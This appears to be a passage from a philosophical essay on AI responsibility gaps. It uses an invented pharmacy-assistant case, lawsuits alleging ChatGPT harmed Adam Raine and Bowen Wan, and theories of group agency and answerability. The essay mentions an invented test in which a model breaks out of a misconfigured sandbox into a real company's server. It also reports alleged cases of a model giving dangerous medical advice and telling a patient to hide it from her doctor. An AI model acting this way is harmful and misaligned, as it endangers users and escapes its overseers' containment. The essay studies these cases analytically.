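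Ignorance can also produce something like a responsibility gap, even if both companies are responsible on the yes-or-no definitions. Suppose the provider assumes that any pharmacy will review the answers, while the pharmacy believes the 0.1% figure because it assumes the provider has trained the fault away. The provider thinks retraining would stop only three dangerous answers for a customer of this size, and the pharmacy thinks review would stop 1.8. Together, their scores correspond to 4.8 answers, although they could have prevented 57. If both assumptions were reasonable, most of the harm may be nobody's fault. But a provider that hasn't asked whether its customers check the answers has little basis for its assumption, and the same is true of a pharmacy that hasn't asked about the training.

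### Joint causation and proportionality

The 27 dangerous answers that either company could have stopped are cases of joint causation. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, defines this as an outcome that two or more conditions are together enough to produce, but that would not occur if any of them were missing. In his example, a self-driving car's software misclassifies a gap in the fog as a clear road and speeds the car up. The owner has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly on wet roads. The car skids and crashes, which neither the software nor the tyres would have caused alone. In overdetermination, each condition would have been enough on its own, as when two assassins each fire a fatal bullet.

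Sara Bernstein's *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility* examines Proportionality, the principle that an agent's responsibility for an outcome is proportionate to their actual causal contribution to it. She finds that the principle gives different results depending on what causation is. If causing something means transferring energy to it, an assassin whose bullet could kill by itself contributes more than one whose bullet could kill only together with another bullet. If it means making a difference, the first assassin contributes less, because the victim would have died without him.

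Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs, in *Graded Causation and Moral Responsibility*, defend Proportionality and propose measuring how close each cause comes to being sufficient by itself. On this measure, the assassin whose bullet could kill by itself contributes more. Others doubt that causation has degrees at all, a doubt that Demirtas (2022), in *Causation comes in degrees*, tries to answer. The question is still alive: Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025) called an article *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute to Its Writing?*

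Kiener objects that Bernstein's argument for Proportionality confuses causing part of an outcome with partly causing it. When two assassins' bullets together kill a man, each assassin has helped to cause the whole death, not half of it. Similarly, a provider helps to cause the whole of a dangerous answer, not 29% of it. Kiener still accepts that a person's degree of responsibility may depend on their causal contribution, but thinks that each contributor is responsible for the entire outcome.

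Kiener quotes Michael Zimmerman's related point that responsibility "is not to be cut up, like a pie". Someone can be fully responsible without being solely responsible. If a second person joins in a wrong, the first person's responsibility doesn't fall by half, because the presence of another wrongdoer is no excuse. On this view, we should not divide the 27 answers between the companies. The provider could be fully responsible for the 30 that retraining would have stopped, and the pharmacy for the 54 that review would have stopped. These add up to 84, more than the 57 that the two could have prevented, because the 27 count for both companies.

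Some formal measures do give each person less responsibility as more people take part. Chockler and Halpern hold that if a candidate wins an election 11–0, each voter is less responsible for the victory than if the result had been 6–5. Five voters would have to switch sides before any one vote became decisive, which gives each of the 11 a degree of

1 / (1 + 5) = 1/6

After a 6–5 result, each winning vote is decisive and has a degree of 1. For the 27 answers that either company could have stopped, each company's omission was decisive as things stood, so both get a degree of 1. So even on this measure, the pharmacy's omission doesn't reduce the provider's responsibility for these answers.

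Zimmerman's view seems right about blame, but compensation has to be divided, because an injured patient should receive the cost of her treatment only once. The Shapley value might be a sensible basis for deciding how much each company pays, but a provider that paid 29% would not therefore be only 29% to blame.

### Mapping the actors

A fault in a real product may involve many more than two parties, and often nobody has reliable figures for the measures they could have taken. *Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) offers a method for such cases that uses diagrams instead of scores. Users draw the chain of events that led to a harm, then connect each actor to the events for which they might be responsible. They consider causes first, then the duties that came with each actor's role, then legal liability and finally moral responsibility.

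To be morally responsible for an event in the basic sense, an actor must be a cause of it under the NESS test. The actor must also have been practically able to choose not to be a cause, must not have acted in ignorance, and must have been able to foresee the consequences. To be accountable, and so deserve blame, the actor must also have fallen short of a moral duty or a general standard of care.

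Porter and colleagues apply this to an invented collision. A crewless ship loses its connection to the remote operator and begins to steer itself. Heavy rain and salt on its poorly maintained cameras prevent its software from identifying another vessel in time, and several of that vessel's crew die. The operator's failure to send a steering signal doesn't make him responsible, because he couldn't have sent one without the connection. But he might have been able to raise an alarm. The ship's owner could have maintained the cameras and probably foresaw that neglecting them made a collision more likely.

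Here is how the method might apply to the pharmacy's dangerous answers:

| | Cause | Control | Knowledge | Possible failure of duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Sold the model without fixing the fault | Could have retrained it or warned customers | Knew the 3%, but not the number of risky questions | Not telling a pharmacy about a known danger |
| Pharmacy | Launched without review | Could have had a pharmacist check the answers | Knew the number of questions, and could have discovered the 3% | Not testing medical advice |
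| Patient | Asked the question | Could have asked a pharmacist | Had no reason to suspect the answer | None |

The table shows that the provider's missing figure leaves only one entry incomplete, and that the pharmacy could have completed its own. It also helps avoid blaming whoever was closest to the harm, a danger that worries Porter and colleagues. A pharmacist who had to approve 500 answers an hour would be part of the chain of causes, but could hardly have checked the answers properly.

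Whoever fills in such a table still has to judge which actors to include, how much a company should have foreseen and whether a measure was practical. Porter and colleagues treat causation as yes or no in their diagrams, and leave users to discuss whether some causes deserve more weight and whether that should affect moral responsibility. They also ask when a manufacturer has made a system safe enough if no amount of training will enable it to recognise every obstacle, but they don't try to answer. The pharmacy's provider would face the same question after retraining its model, because 30 dangerous answers a year would still reach patients unless the pharmacy checked them.

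## Whether a company or a group can meet both conditions

In the pharmacy case, each company lacks a number that the other has. A company that trains a model and also offers it in its own product could have both numbers, so it looks like the clearest candidate for meeting both conditions. OpenAI does this with ChatGPT, and a lawsuit over the death of a teenager, Adam Raine, is largely about what the company knew and could have done.

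### What the Raine family alleges

Adam Raine started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and later confided in it about his distress. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025, aged 16. That August his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), they accused the company of making design choices that put engagement before safety. They amended the complaint in October, and Ostrovsky (2025) reports that their lawyers now accuse OpenAI of intentional misconduct rather than reckless indifference, which could raise the damages.

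The change also matters for blame. On Zimmerman and Rosen's strict view, indifference alone might not be enough for blame, but someone who deliberately exposes users to a danger they know about comes much closer to meeting the standard.

The fullest account of the family's case is the *First Amended Complaint* by their law firm, Edelson PC. OpenAI denies the allegations. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's moderation software scored every message and image for signs of self-harm and flagged 377 of Adam's messages, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. ChatGPT's memory feature had also recorded that he was 16. But the last photograph he uploaded, which showed that he was in immediate danger, scored 0%.

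As for control, Edelson PC alleges that OpenAI could have ended the conversations, directed Adam to sources of help or passed his messages to a human reviewer, and points out that ChatGPT already refused requests for copyrighted books. In May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI allegedly replaced its rule that ChatGPT must refuse to discuss self-harm with one requiring it to stay in the conversation without encouraging self-harm. In February 2025, the company allegedly removed self-harm from its list of disallowed content. The firm also says that Altman brought the launch forward to beat Google by a day, which cut months of planned safety tests to a week, and that he overruled staff who wanted more time.

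If this is true, OpenAI had important knowledge that the pharmacy's provider lacked. The provider can say it did not know which patient its model would mislead, but OpenAI's software had been flagging a particular user for months, while there was still time to help him.

But these figures describe what software recorded, and they do not show whether anyone at OpenAI knew about it. The family also relies on OpenAI's August 2025 statement that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. OpenAI said it had learned this "over time", which leaves open whether it knew in April. Edelson PC allows that OpenAI may have discovered the weakness either before launch or in the months afterwards.

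The test results in GPT-5's system card may be better evidence of what OpenAI should have known. According to the complaint, GPT-4o scored 100% on requests for self-harm instructions when testers asked a single question, but 73.5% when the conversation lasted several turns. Although OpenAI published the lower figure only after Adam's death, it could have run the longer test before launch, since long conversations were an ordinary use of the product.

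### What OpenAI answers, and where the case stands

Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes a filing in which OpenAI attributes the harm at least partly to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use". OpenAI is both shifting responsibility to Adam for breaking the rules and denying that it could have foreseen what he did.

The claim that the use was unforeseeable is difficult to reconcile with the rules OpenAI allegedly wrote for conversations about suicide. A company that decides how its product should respond to suicidal users has foreseen that there will be some. OpenAI could still say that it didn't foresee a user getting past its safeguards in this particular way, but the strength of that defence depends on how well it tested them.

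OpenAI makes a similar argument in a lawsuit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The company says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. This claim is about a particular harm, and its strength depends on what the gunman typed into ChatGPT.

Even with good warning signs, it isn't obvious what a company should do about them. If a person spent five minutes on each of the roughly 1.2 million users a week who, by OpenAI's estimate, show signs of suicidal planning or intent, the reviews would take

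1,200,000 × 5 ÷ 60 = 100,000 hours a week

or about 2,500 full-time reviewers, before counting false alarms. A company of OpenAI's size might manage this, but it would also have to read a great many private conversations. Ending every conversation about suicide would be cheap, but it might leave some people with nobody to talk to. Such difficulties might justify one response over another. They don't show that OpenAI lacked control, because it chose the response.

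No court has decided whether the family's account is true. On 3 February 2026, in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, Judge Stephen Murphy of the Superior Court of California coordinated the Raine case with 11 others against OpenAI. OpenAI supported coordination and the Raines opposed it. The judge put all 12 cases on hold until a trial judge was assigned, and made no finding on whether OpenAI had done anything wrong. The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) describes the order as a sign that lawsuits over AI harms have grown from isolated complaints into large-scale product litigation.

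A trial might not settle the moral question either. One of the family's claims is strict liability for a defective design, and a jury could find OpenAI liable on that claim without finding that it had been careless.

A newer lawsuit, which joins the coordinated cases, resembles the pharmacy case. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, allege that GPT-4o planned her withdrawal from her seizure medicine over about 25 days and told her not to mention it to her doctor. OpenAI has not yet answered in court. A spokesperson called the case heartbreaking and said Wan had used a model the company has since discontinued.

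Her parents' lawyers compare two of OpenAI's rules for its models. Users cannot override the rule against reproducing copyrighted text, but the guidance against regulated medical advice has less authority. The lawyers conclude that OpenAI knew how to build the protection Wan needed. The comparison shows that OpenAI can give some rules priority over users' wishes. It is weaker evidence that a ban on medication advice would have worked or been better overall, since the ban might also stop the model from explaining a leaflet. OpenAI says that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness each week, so it knows how common such questions are. To have both numbers in the pharmacy case, it would also need to know how often GPT-4o gave dangerous answers about medicines.

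### List and Pettit on group agents

Asking what OpenAI knew assumes that a company can know something. Christian List and Philip Pettit defend a view of this kind in *Group Agency* (2011). They think an agent must represent the world in some way, have goals, and be able to act on its representation to pursue them. A company can do all of this. Its test results and forecasts represent the world, its plans set out goals, and its procedures let it act on the results and forecasts to pursue those goals.

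List and Pettit use a puzzle about voting to answer the objection that "the company believes" is only shorthand for what most of its members believe. Suppose three managers at the pharmacy's provider agree that they should warn customers if and only if the model often gives in and patients are likely to use it.

| | Does the model often give in? | Are patients likely to use it? | Should we warn customers? |
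|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each manager is consistent, but a majority accepts each reason for a warning and a majority rejects the warning. To avoid this, the managers could vote only on the two reasons and let the conclusion follow. The company would then decide to warn its customers, although two of the three managers think a warning is unnecessary.

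List and Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem is general. Roughly, no voting procedure can guarantee consistent answers to a set of connected questions if it counts everyone equally and settles each question in the same way, using only members' views on that question. A group that wants to be consistent must therefore sometimes adopt a judgment that most of its members reject. List and Pettit take this to show that a group's judgments are not merely a summary of its members' judgments.

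On their account, an agent is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and get evidence about its options, and has the control needed to choose between them. The second and third requirements are close to the epistemic and control conditions, respectively.

One objection is that a company can't meet the control condition, because everything it does is done by some person. List and Pettit answer with the example of a closed flask that cracks when the water in it boils. A particular molecule triggers the crack, but the temperature of the water made it almost certain that some molecule would. Similarly, one employee may press the button that launches a faulty product, but the company's bonuses and deadlines made it almost certain that someone would. Both the employee and the company have some control, so blaming the company doesn't excuse the employee.

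Storrs-Fox, in *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, explains why it can matter to blame a group as well as the individuals in it. In Britain's infected blood scandal, the health service gave contaminated blood products to thousands of patients despite a known risk. Many individuals made mistakes, but each may have contributed little or understood only part of the situation, so their individual responsibility may fall far short of the seriousness of what happened. Storrs-Fox thinks the British state, as a group agent, can be fully culpable.

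Storrs-Fox adds that culpable agents must be able to grasp moral considerations, which a company can do through its human members. If AI agents take over some of those members' jobs, the company keeps this ability, but it is culpable for a particular action only if it could apply the ability to that action. He thinks this requires people to play an appropriate part in producing the action.

If a company's software flags a user and continues the conversation, the fact that no person saw the flag is a weak excuse. People decided how the software would respond to flags, and they could have considered then what would happen to someone in danger. The excuse would be stronger if those people had no way to know that such cases would arise.

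### Information that nobody has put together

Suppose a single company trains the model and runs the medicines assistant. Its testing team knows that the model gives dangerous answers to 3% of patients who insist, and its product team knows that 2,000 patients a year insist. The teams have never spoken. It is unclear whether the company knows that it should expect 60 dangerous answers a year.

Even if a company knows every fact its employees know between them, it may not know what those facts together imply. The same is true of one person. Jon, in Miller's example, had both facts about the dog and the chocolate but never connected them. If Jon didn't know that he was endangering the dog, it's hard to see why the company should count as knowing about the 60 answers.

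List and Pettit's account also seems to favour a stricter test of what a company believes. If a company's beliefs are the representations that guide what it does, then a figure in one team's spreadsheet isn't yet the company's belief when it cannot reach anyone who would use it to make decisions.

The stricter test is dangerous because it rewards companies for keeping their departments apart. A company could tell its testers never to speak to its sales staff and then plead ignorance of the test results. But that instruction would be a benighting act, like throwing away a manual unread. Even when nobody intends to hide anything, a company can connect its facts more easily than Jon could, because a manager can arrange a monthly meeting between two teams, while a person can't easily make himself notice something.

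So the company whose two teams didn't talk to each other may not have known about the 60 answers, but it should have known. A defender of the regress argument would ask whether anyone at the company realised that the teams ought to talk. On most other views, it is enough that a competently run company selling medical advice would have made sure they talked.

The flags in the Raine case raise the same problem. If they never influenced any decision, then under the stricter test OpenAI may not have known that Adam was in danger. That would help OpenAI against the charge that it knowingly ignored him, but it would also mean that the company built a detector for self-harm without making sure that a person or system would act on it.

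A company can hardly excuse itself by saying that its information was scattered if that information reached the people in charge. OpenAI knew of its testers' doubts when it launched the sycophantic update of April 2025, and Edelson PC makes a similar claim about the launch of GPT-4o a year earlier. If Altman did overrule his safety staff, their warning had reached him.

The family had to sue three OpenAI entities. According to the complaint, the nonprofit parent publishes the rules for the models, one subsidiary develops and sells ChatGPT, and another owns the intellectual property. If every registered company were a separate moral agent, an integrated company could create a responsibility gap by setting up a subsidiary. List and Pettit's test is whether the parts make judgments and act on them together. The three entities may well pass it, since Altman allegedly directed ChatGPT's design,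 safety policies and deployment.

### Two companies with a contract

Together, the provider and the pharmacy also have both numbers and ways to change both. But they can jointly meet the conditions only if they form an agent.

Storrs-Fox thinks the left-handed employees of a company are probably not a group agent, because as a group they have no goals of their own and coordinate only as part of the whole company. The provider and the pharmacy seem to be in a similar position. Each has its own goals and makes its own decisions. Their contract sets a price, some permitted uses and a way to cancel, but gives them no procedure for judging together whether the assistant is safe. Buying a train ticket also creates a contract, but it doesn't make the customer and the railway a group agent.

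*Socializing Responsibility* (2018) defends a more permissive view. It uses a case from Derk Pereboom in which neuroscientists secretly manipulate a man called Plum into committing a murder. Philosophers usually ask whether Plum responds to reasons. The essay suggests asking whether anything in the situation does, and counting that as the agent, even if it consists of several people. Each neuroscientist might react to only a small part of the information and not understand what they are all doing. If their reactions together respond to reasons in the right way, the whole system might be responsible for the murder.

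On this view, scattered information doesn't prevent a group from meeting the control condition. The provider and the pharmacy could then be an agent without a joint procedure, provided that the pair responds to reasons. We can test this by imagining other figures. Suppose the provider retrains its model when it gives in to more than 5% of insistent patients, and the pharmacy sends these patients to a pharmacist when there are more than 5,000 a year. With the model giving in to 4.9% of 4,900 patients, neither company acts:

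4,900 × 0.049 ≈ 240 dangerous answers a year

With 6% of 50 patients, the provider retrains the model:

50 × 0.06 = 3 dangerous answers a year

Together, the two companies react to three dangerous answers but not to 240, so as a pair they fail Fischer and Ravizza's requirement of an understandable pattern. Each company might still meet that requirement separately, since each reacts sensibly to its own number.

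The companies could fix this by sending each other their figures every month and responding to the product. But then at least one company would know both figures, and we would no longer need to appeal to the pair to explain who met the epistemic condition. The idea of a joint agent would be more useful if both companies sent their figures in confidence to a joint safety committee with the power to suspend the assistant. The committee would know things that neither company knew, and it would be natural to hold it responsible for ignoring that information.

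People can also be blameworthy for failing to form a group. Imagine four strangers on a beach who see a swimmer in trouble. It takes all four to launch the lifeboat, and they stand watching until the swimmer drowns. They weren't a group agent, and none of them could have launched the boat alone. But any of them could have shouted to the others, and that is what we would blame them for. (If one of them shouted and the rest ignored her, she would have a good excuse.)

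The same reasoning applies to the provider and the pharmacy, since neither needed the other's number to see that it should get in touch. But unlike the stranger on the beach, a pharmacy that gets no answer can still protect people by itself.

### Many hands or a collective agent

The problem of many hands is the difficulty of saying who is responsible for an outcome when many people have contributed to it. In *Uncovering the gap*, Llorca Albareda (2025) argues that the responsibility gaps attributed to AI reduce either to this problem or to the problem of collective agency, depending on what kind of agent one takes an AI system to be. An earlier summary of the argument (Llorca Albareda, 2024) distinguishes three views. If AI systems are moral agents that can be responsible, we should understand them as part of a responsible collective agent. If they are moral agents without responsibility,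 or not moral agents at all, the gaps reduce to the problem of many hands.

The choice between these views is not settled. According to *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?*, List has suggested that AI systems might bear responsibility just as organisations do. Storrs-Fox agrees with those who think present AI systems can't grasp moral matters and so aren't culpable.

The pharmacy case fits the description of many hands well. The split between the two numbers would be the same if the product were a medical device with a 3% failure rate. Mihaela Constantinescu and Muel Kaptein, who wrote about language models in organisations in 2025, also use the idea of many hands, which business ethics has discussed for decades. They think language models make the problem worse, and they want to examine agents at several levels and the interactions between them. This gives an investigator more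 to examine, though we cannot blame an interaction between two companies itself.

AI can involve a kind of ignorance that many hands doesn't explain, though this kind isn't unique to AI either. In the usual cases of many hands, somebody who collected what every contributor knew would understand what had happened. That wouldn't have helped before Betley's experiment, because nobody knew that training on insecure code could cause emergent misalignment. Similarly, a drug can have a side effect that no doctor, manufacturer or regulator has yet discovered. If nobody could reasonably have discovered it, the resulting harm looks more like an accident than a failure to divide responsibility properly.

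Llorca Albareda accepts that AI has some distinctive features. It gives people new things to be responsible for, such as large databases and training criteria, and AI systems are more numerous and widespread than other technologies. These features may make a gap more common or more damaging without making it a new kind of moral problem. That could still be a good reason for a regulator to treat AI separately.

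### A security test with a contractor

Much depends on how two companies work together, as an invented case shows. A provider wants to know whether its new model can break into computer networks. It hires a contractor, which builds an imitation network and assures the provider that the network has no outside connection. But a wrong setting has left the network connected to the internet. The model, told to enter every machine it can find, gets into a real company's server.

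The case again seems to fit the argument for a responsibility gap. The provider knew how capable the model was and chose its task, but didn't control the network. The contractor controlled the network but had never seen the model's earlier test results. Neither knew the connection was open.

These companies are closer to being a group agent than the pharmacy and its provider, since they planned the test together and shared an aim. If engineers from both companies watch the test and can stop it, they can apply their moral understanding to what the model does, as Storrs-Fox requires. If they start the test on Friday evening and read the results on Monday, their only part in the attack is deciding to start the test. The group could be culpable for that decision, but it is less clear that it could be culpable for the particular attack.

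Holding this group to account would be awkward. *Socializing Responsibility* mentions dissolving a group as a way to sanction it without harming its members, but this group was going to dissolve anyway when the contract ended. The server's owner would probably prefer to deal with the two companies.

She would have good grounds for complaint against both companies, even without showing that they had formed a group. The contractor could have tried to reach an outside address from inside the network before the test. The provider could have asked to see the result. Neither precaution required information that only the other company had, because both knew the model would attack whatever it could reach.

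As with the pharmacy, the provider would have a much better excuse if the contractor had falsely claimed to have run that check than if the provider had accepted a general assurance just before running an attack.

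## Responsibility that does not require both conditions

If the contractor lied about its check and the provider had every reason to believe the lie, the provider may not be to blame for the attack. But the provider was still involved, so the server's owner could expect it to explain why it ran the test and what it did to keep the model contained. Some philosophers think that owing such an explanation is itself a kind of moral responsibility, and that a party can have this responsibility without having had both knowledge and control.

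### Strict moral answerability

Kiener holds that a person is morally answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and already had an obligation to guard against harm of that type. He calls this strict moral answerability because it requires no fault, so a person can be answerable even if they did everything the obligation demanded.

Kiener's main example, taken from Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child. Kiener assumes the driver was not negligent and could not have foreseen the accident. The driver is still answerable, because he caused the accident and everyone who drives has an obligation to guard against hitting people.

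The argument for this begins with the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason doesn't disappear when someone fails to act on it. If parents have a reason to take their children to the beach today and don't, they should do the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow or at least apologising. Kiener extends this to obligations. The driver took every reasonable precaution, so in one sense he met his obligation. But the precautions were supposed to prevent what happened, so he now has to do the next best thing.

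At the very least, the driver must acknowledge his part in the death, explain what happened from his side and assure the parents that he took care. If he called the death bad luck and went home, he would be treating them with disrespect, which would harm them again. They are entitled to ask for an answer even if they already know that he wasn't at fault. It can be as short as saying that he did his best and failed.

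Kiener offers this as the best explanation of what we expect from the driver, but admits that the argument is not conclusive. Kindness to the bereaved doesn't seem enough to explain these expectations, because a passer-by who saw the accident should also be kind, yet the parents would not ask him to account for himself. David Shoemaker, who ties answerability to people's judgments, reaches the opposite conclusion about the driver, because the driver made no judgment that he would now endorse or revise.

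### From the lorry driver to developers and users

Kiener then imagines a fatal crash involving a self-driving vehicle. Engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers, safety consultants and the vehicle's user all contributed to it. He thinks everyone who develops or uses such a vehicle shares a general obligation to guard against it hitting people. Each also has obligations that come with their role. For example, engineers must build in fail-safes, testers must try unusual conditions, and users must stay alert.

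A small contribution is enough to make someone answerable, because answerability does not come in degrees. A larger contribution may strengthen a person's obligation to answer and be a reason to approach them first. Kiener concludes that AI produces an abundance of responsibility where others see a gap.

On this view, both companies in the pharmacy case are answerable. The provider contributed to the dangerous answers, and because it tested its model for this fault, it could hardly deny that guarding against the fault was part of its job. Pharmacies were obliged to give safe advice long before they used software. Neither company can avoid responsibility by pointing out that the other had the missing figure.

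The view also covers the unlucky manager whose hundred tests revealed nothing. He is not to blame for the launch, and he has a good answer if a patient's daughter asks why the assistant told her father to double his dose, but he still owes her that answer.

The electricity company contributed too, but it has no obligation to guard against bad medical advice, so it doesn't have to answer for the harm. Who is answerable therefore depends mostly on who has the obligation, and the obligation itself seems to depend on knowledge and control. It would be unfair to require people to guard against a kind of harm that they could do nothing about or had no reason to think of. Kiener describes the general obligation as one to guard against the risks normally associated with an activity. So his view apparently still requires knowledge and control of the kind of harm, though not of the particular harm.

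This makes little difference to the pharmacy, where everyone knows that wrong doses are dangerous. It matters more for emergent misalignment. Suppose a firm had fine-tuned a model on insecure code in 2024, and the model had advised a user to have her husband killed. It is doubtful that anyone then had an obligation to guard against such fine-tuning producing such advice, but someone did have an obligation to guard against dangerous advice in general. Whether anyone must answer for the harm would again depend on how generally we describe it.

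### Too many people to ask

Kiener accepts that when a great many people are answerable, nobody has the time or means to hold them all to account, and that singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust.

Kiener's solution is for someone to take responsibility. A party that declares it will answer for a harm gives others permission to hold it to account, so they do it no injustice by starting with it. Critics of earlier proposals about taking responsibility objected that nobody can create responsibility just by announcing it. Kiener can reply that the party was already answerable, and that the declaration only makes it fair to pick that party.

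The pharmacy could do this by printing a telephone number on the assistant's first screen and promising to answer for every reply. Patients would benefit from knowing whom to call. But the pharmacy could not explain why the provider had not disclosed the 3%. If patients stopped asking once the pharmacy had answered, its declaration would protect the provider, which knew most about the fault.

The dilemma isn't very serious when only two companies are involved, because a patient can write to both. It is more serious when hundreds of engineers have worked on a vehicle, but even then, starting with those who contributed most need not be arbitrary.

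### Whether an explanation is enough

An obvious objection is that owing someone an explanation is less than being to blame, so Kiener's view does not close the gap in blame. Suppose the provider explains, fully and truthfully, that it knew about the 3%, calculated that fixing it would delay the release by two months, and decided to go ahead. The patient's family would then have a complete explanation, but they would probably be angrier than before.

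Kiener replies that a responsibility gap exists only where responsibility is needed but absent. Nobody complains, for example, that no human is responsible for the movements of the planets. He thinks that if people had a fair and workable practice of answering to each other for harm, it would be unclear what blame could add. Blame may still be warranted and useful when the answers reveal that someone was at fault, but he thinks we should not start out looking for someone to blame.

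This reply is convincing when nobody was at fault. The child's parents may want to blame the driver, but he did nothing blameworthy, and he can still offer them an honest answer, among other things. In the provider's case, the answer reveals that the provider was at fault, so blame is appropriate again under Kiener's own rule.

In the harder, intermediate cases, several companies each fell slightly short, and the harm seems to call for more blame than their small faults add up to. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, defines a gap as this kind of mismatch between the responsibility that leading theories can attribute and the amount that people strongly feel someone should bear. He notes that an explanation does not obviously fill such a gap when people want redress. He also wonders whether a new chief executive can genuinely apologise for something the company did before she joined.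 She can certainly explain it, which suggests that explaining and apologising have different requirements.

### A gap in control

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, think that philosophers have misidentified the problem. They define a responsibility gap as a case in which an artificial agent, such as a company or an autonomous machine, did something for which blame is fitting, although no human is available to blame. They then argue that no such case is possible:

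1. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to attribute it to someone.
2. There can be a reason to do something only if it is possible to do it.
3. So if blame is fitting, it is possible to attribute it to someone.

The second step can be disputed, since a bankrupt man still seems to have a reason to repay his creditors. But even if the argument succeeds, it refutes a stronger claim than the one about providers and deployers. The claim about them is only that nobody is responsible although it *seems* that somebody should be, and a feeling can conflict with a theory without any contradiction in the facts.

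Their explanation of why people believe in responsibility gaps is more useful. They distinguish operators, who take a direct part in what an organisation or machine does, from enablers, who set it up, such as designers, manufacturers, safety officers and regulators. Suppose a plant's safety managers fail to put a safety measure in place, and a machine injures a worker. The operators on duty have an excuse, but the managers may be indirectly to blame. Anyone who looks only at the operators will think there is a responsibility gap.

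People also tend to ask how much blame a human would deserve for doing what the machine did, which Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call the anthropomorphic mistake. A machine that cannot respond to moral reasons is more like a young child, and no one is puzzled that young children are not blameworthy.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks worry about control gaps. An agent has a control gap when its actual control over what it does falls short of the moral control it should have or, if it can't grasp moral reasons, should imitate. They use "moral control" to mean roughly what Fischer and Ravizza call guidance control. They measure the shortfall by risk, so an agent has a control gap exactly when it exposes other people to morally unacceptable risks. A drunk driver has one even if he gets home without hitting anybody, but a sober driver who has an accident because the sun was in her eyes does not.

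Moral agents have a duty to close their own control gaps, and an artificial agent's enablers have a duty to close the agent's gaps. If they don't, they are in principle to blame even before anyone is hurt. This is an advantage over Kiener's view, under which nobody has to answer until harm has occurred. If 60 dangerous answers a year is an unacceptable risk, launching the assistant was wrong from the start, and would have been just as wrong if no patient had acted on the advice.

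Veluwenkamp and Hindriks recommend four ways to close a control gap. The first two improve the agent's control, and the other two reduce how much control the agent needs.

| Method | What it might mean for the pharmacy |
|---|---|
| Make the agent a moral agent | Not a realistic option for its assistant |
| Meaningful human control, in which people who understand the system can step in and correct it | A pharmacist who sees the patient's claim as well as the answer, and can change the answer |
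| Safety engineering, which puts barriers around the system | Software that sends questions about missed doses to a pharmacist |
| Social control, such as rules about where the system may operate | A regulator that allows only tested assistants to discuss doses |

The duty doesn't settle which enabler should act when there are two of them. Suppose ten dangerous answers a year would be acceptable, because pharmacists on the telephone would make about as many mistakes. (Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think that the standard for machines may well be higher than for people, so ten may be too many.) The provider could close the gap by itself if it reduced the rate at which the model gives in to 0.5%:

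2,000 × 0.005 = 10

The pharmacy could close it by letting only about 333 of the 2,000 questions reach the model:

333 × 0.03 ≈ 10

They could also share the work, with a rate of 1% and 1,000 questions:

1,000 × 0.01 = 10

Each company could say it was waiting for the other to act. They would have to exchange their figures before they could work out how much either had to do.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also say that a control gap in an artificial agent must be due to a failure by its enablers. This seems too strong, because if nobody could have discovered the danger, the enablers are excused by blameless ignorance, an excuse Veluwenkamp and Hindriks accept elsewhere in the article. Their view therefore still requires both conditions for blame, but applies them to the people who set the system up, at the time when they could have made it safer.

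### Why a gap in blame might not matter

Some philosophers deny that responsibility gaps are much of a problem. Peter Königs calls them a "philosophical mirage". According to *When to Fill Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva 2024), Königs holds that a gap exists only if nobody is responsible for what an autonomous system did, the system's autonomy is the reason nobody is responsible, and the harm didn't come from carelessness or malice. Most of the harms that people cite did come from carelessness or malice, so real gaps are rare.

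The pharmacy case also fails it. Da Silva thinks Königs is too quick to dismiss the demand that somebody be held to account, because there are sometimes principled reasons for that demand and because there could be gaps in explanation even if there were no real gaps in blame.

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, accepts that responsibility gaps exist and welcomes some of them. He considers tragic choices, in which even the right decision does serious harm, such as when two patients need the last bed in intensive care. We can deny that the choice is tragic, make a doctor bear the burden of it, or delegate it. Delegating it to a machine is attractive because a machine feels no anguish. Nobody may then be responsible for the harm, but Danaher thinks this is sometimes better than the alternatives.

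Somebody would still have to decide how the machine chooses between patients, so the anguish may only come earlier, when that decision is made. In any case, the argument doesn't help the pharmacy, because when a patient asked whether to double her dose, there was a correct answer, and giving it would have harmed nobody.

The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Are we heading towards a post responsibility era* (2022) suggests that people should sometimes overcome the common desire to blame and punish someone after an accident. Blame can help people defend the values they share, so having no one to blame might do little damage in some uses of AI and a good deal in others. A hospital, for instance, may learn more about a faulty system from its staff if they don't expect punishment.

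How much weight to give the desire for blame depends partly on an older dispute about how responsibility relates to resentment. *Responsibility gaps and technology* attributes the problem to how people think about responsibility, not to any new technology. Followers of Strawson might say that someone is responsible because it is appropriate to resent them. On that view, widespread and considered resentment is some evidence that a responsible party exists. If facts about responsibility instead determine when resentment is appropriate, the resentment may be a mistake.

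Da Silva takes a middle position. He thinks we should fill a gap only when six conditions hold:

- The gap arises where there is a threat of more than trivial harm.
- It is unavoidable, or there are reasons to let it arise.
- Someone can address the harm.
- Doing so would achieve one of the things responsibility is for, such as blame, compensation or an apology.
- There are reasons to call on a particular person to do it.
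- Nothing else would achieve the same good.

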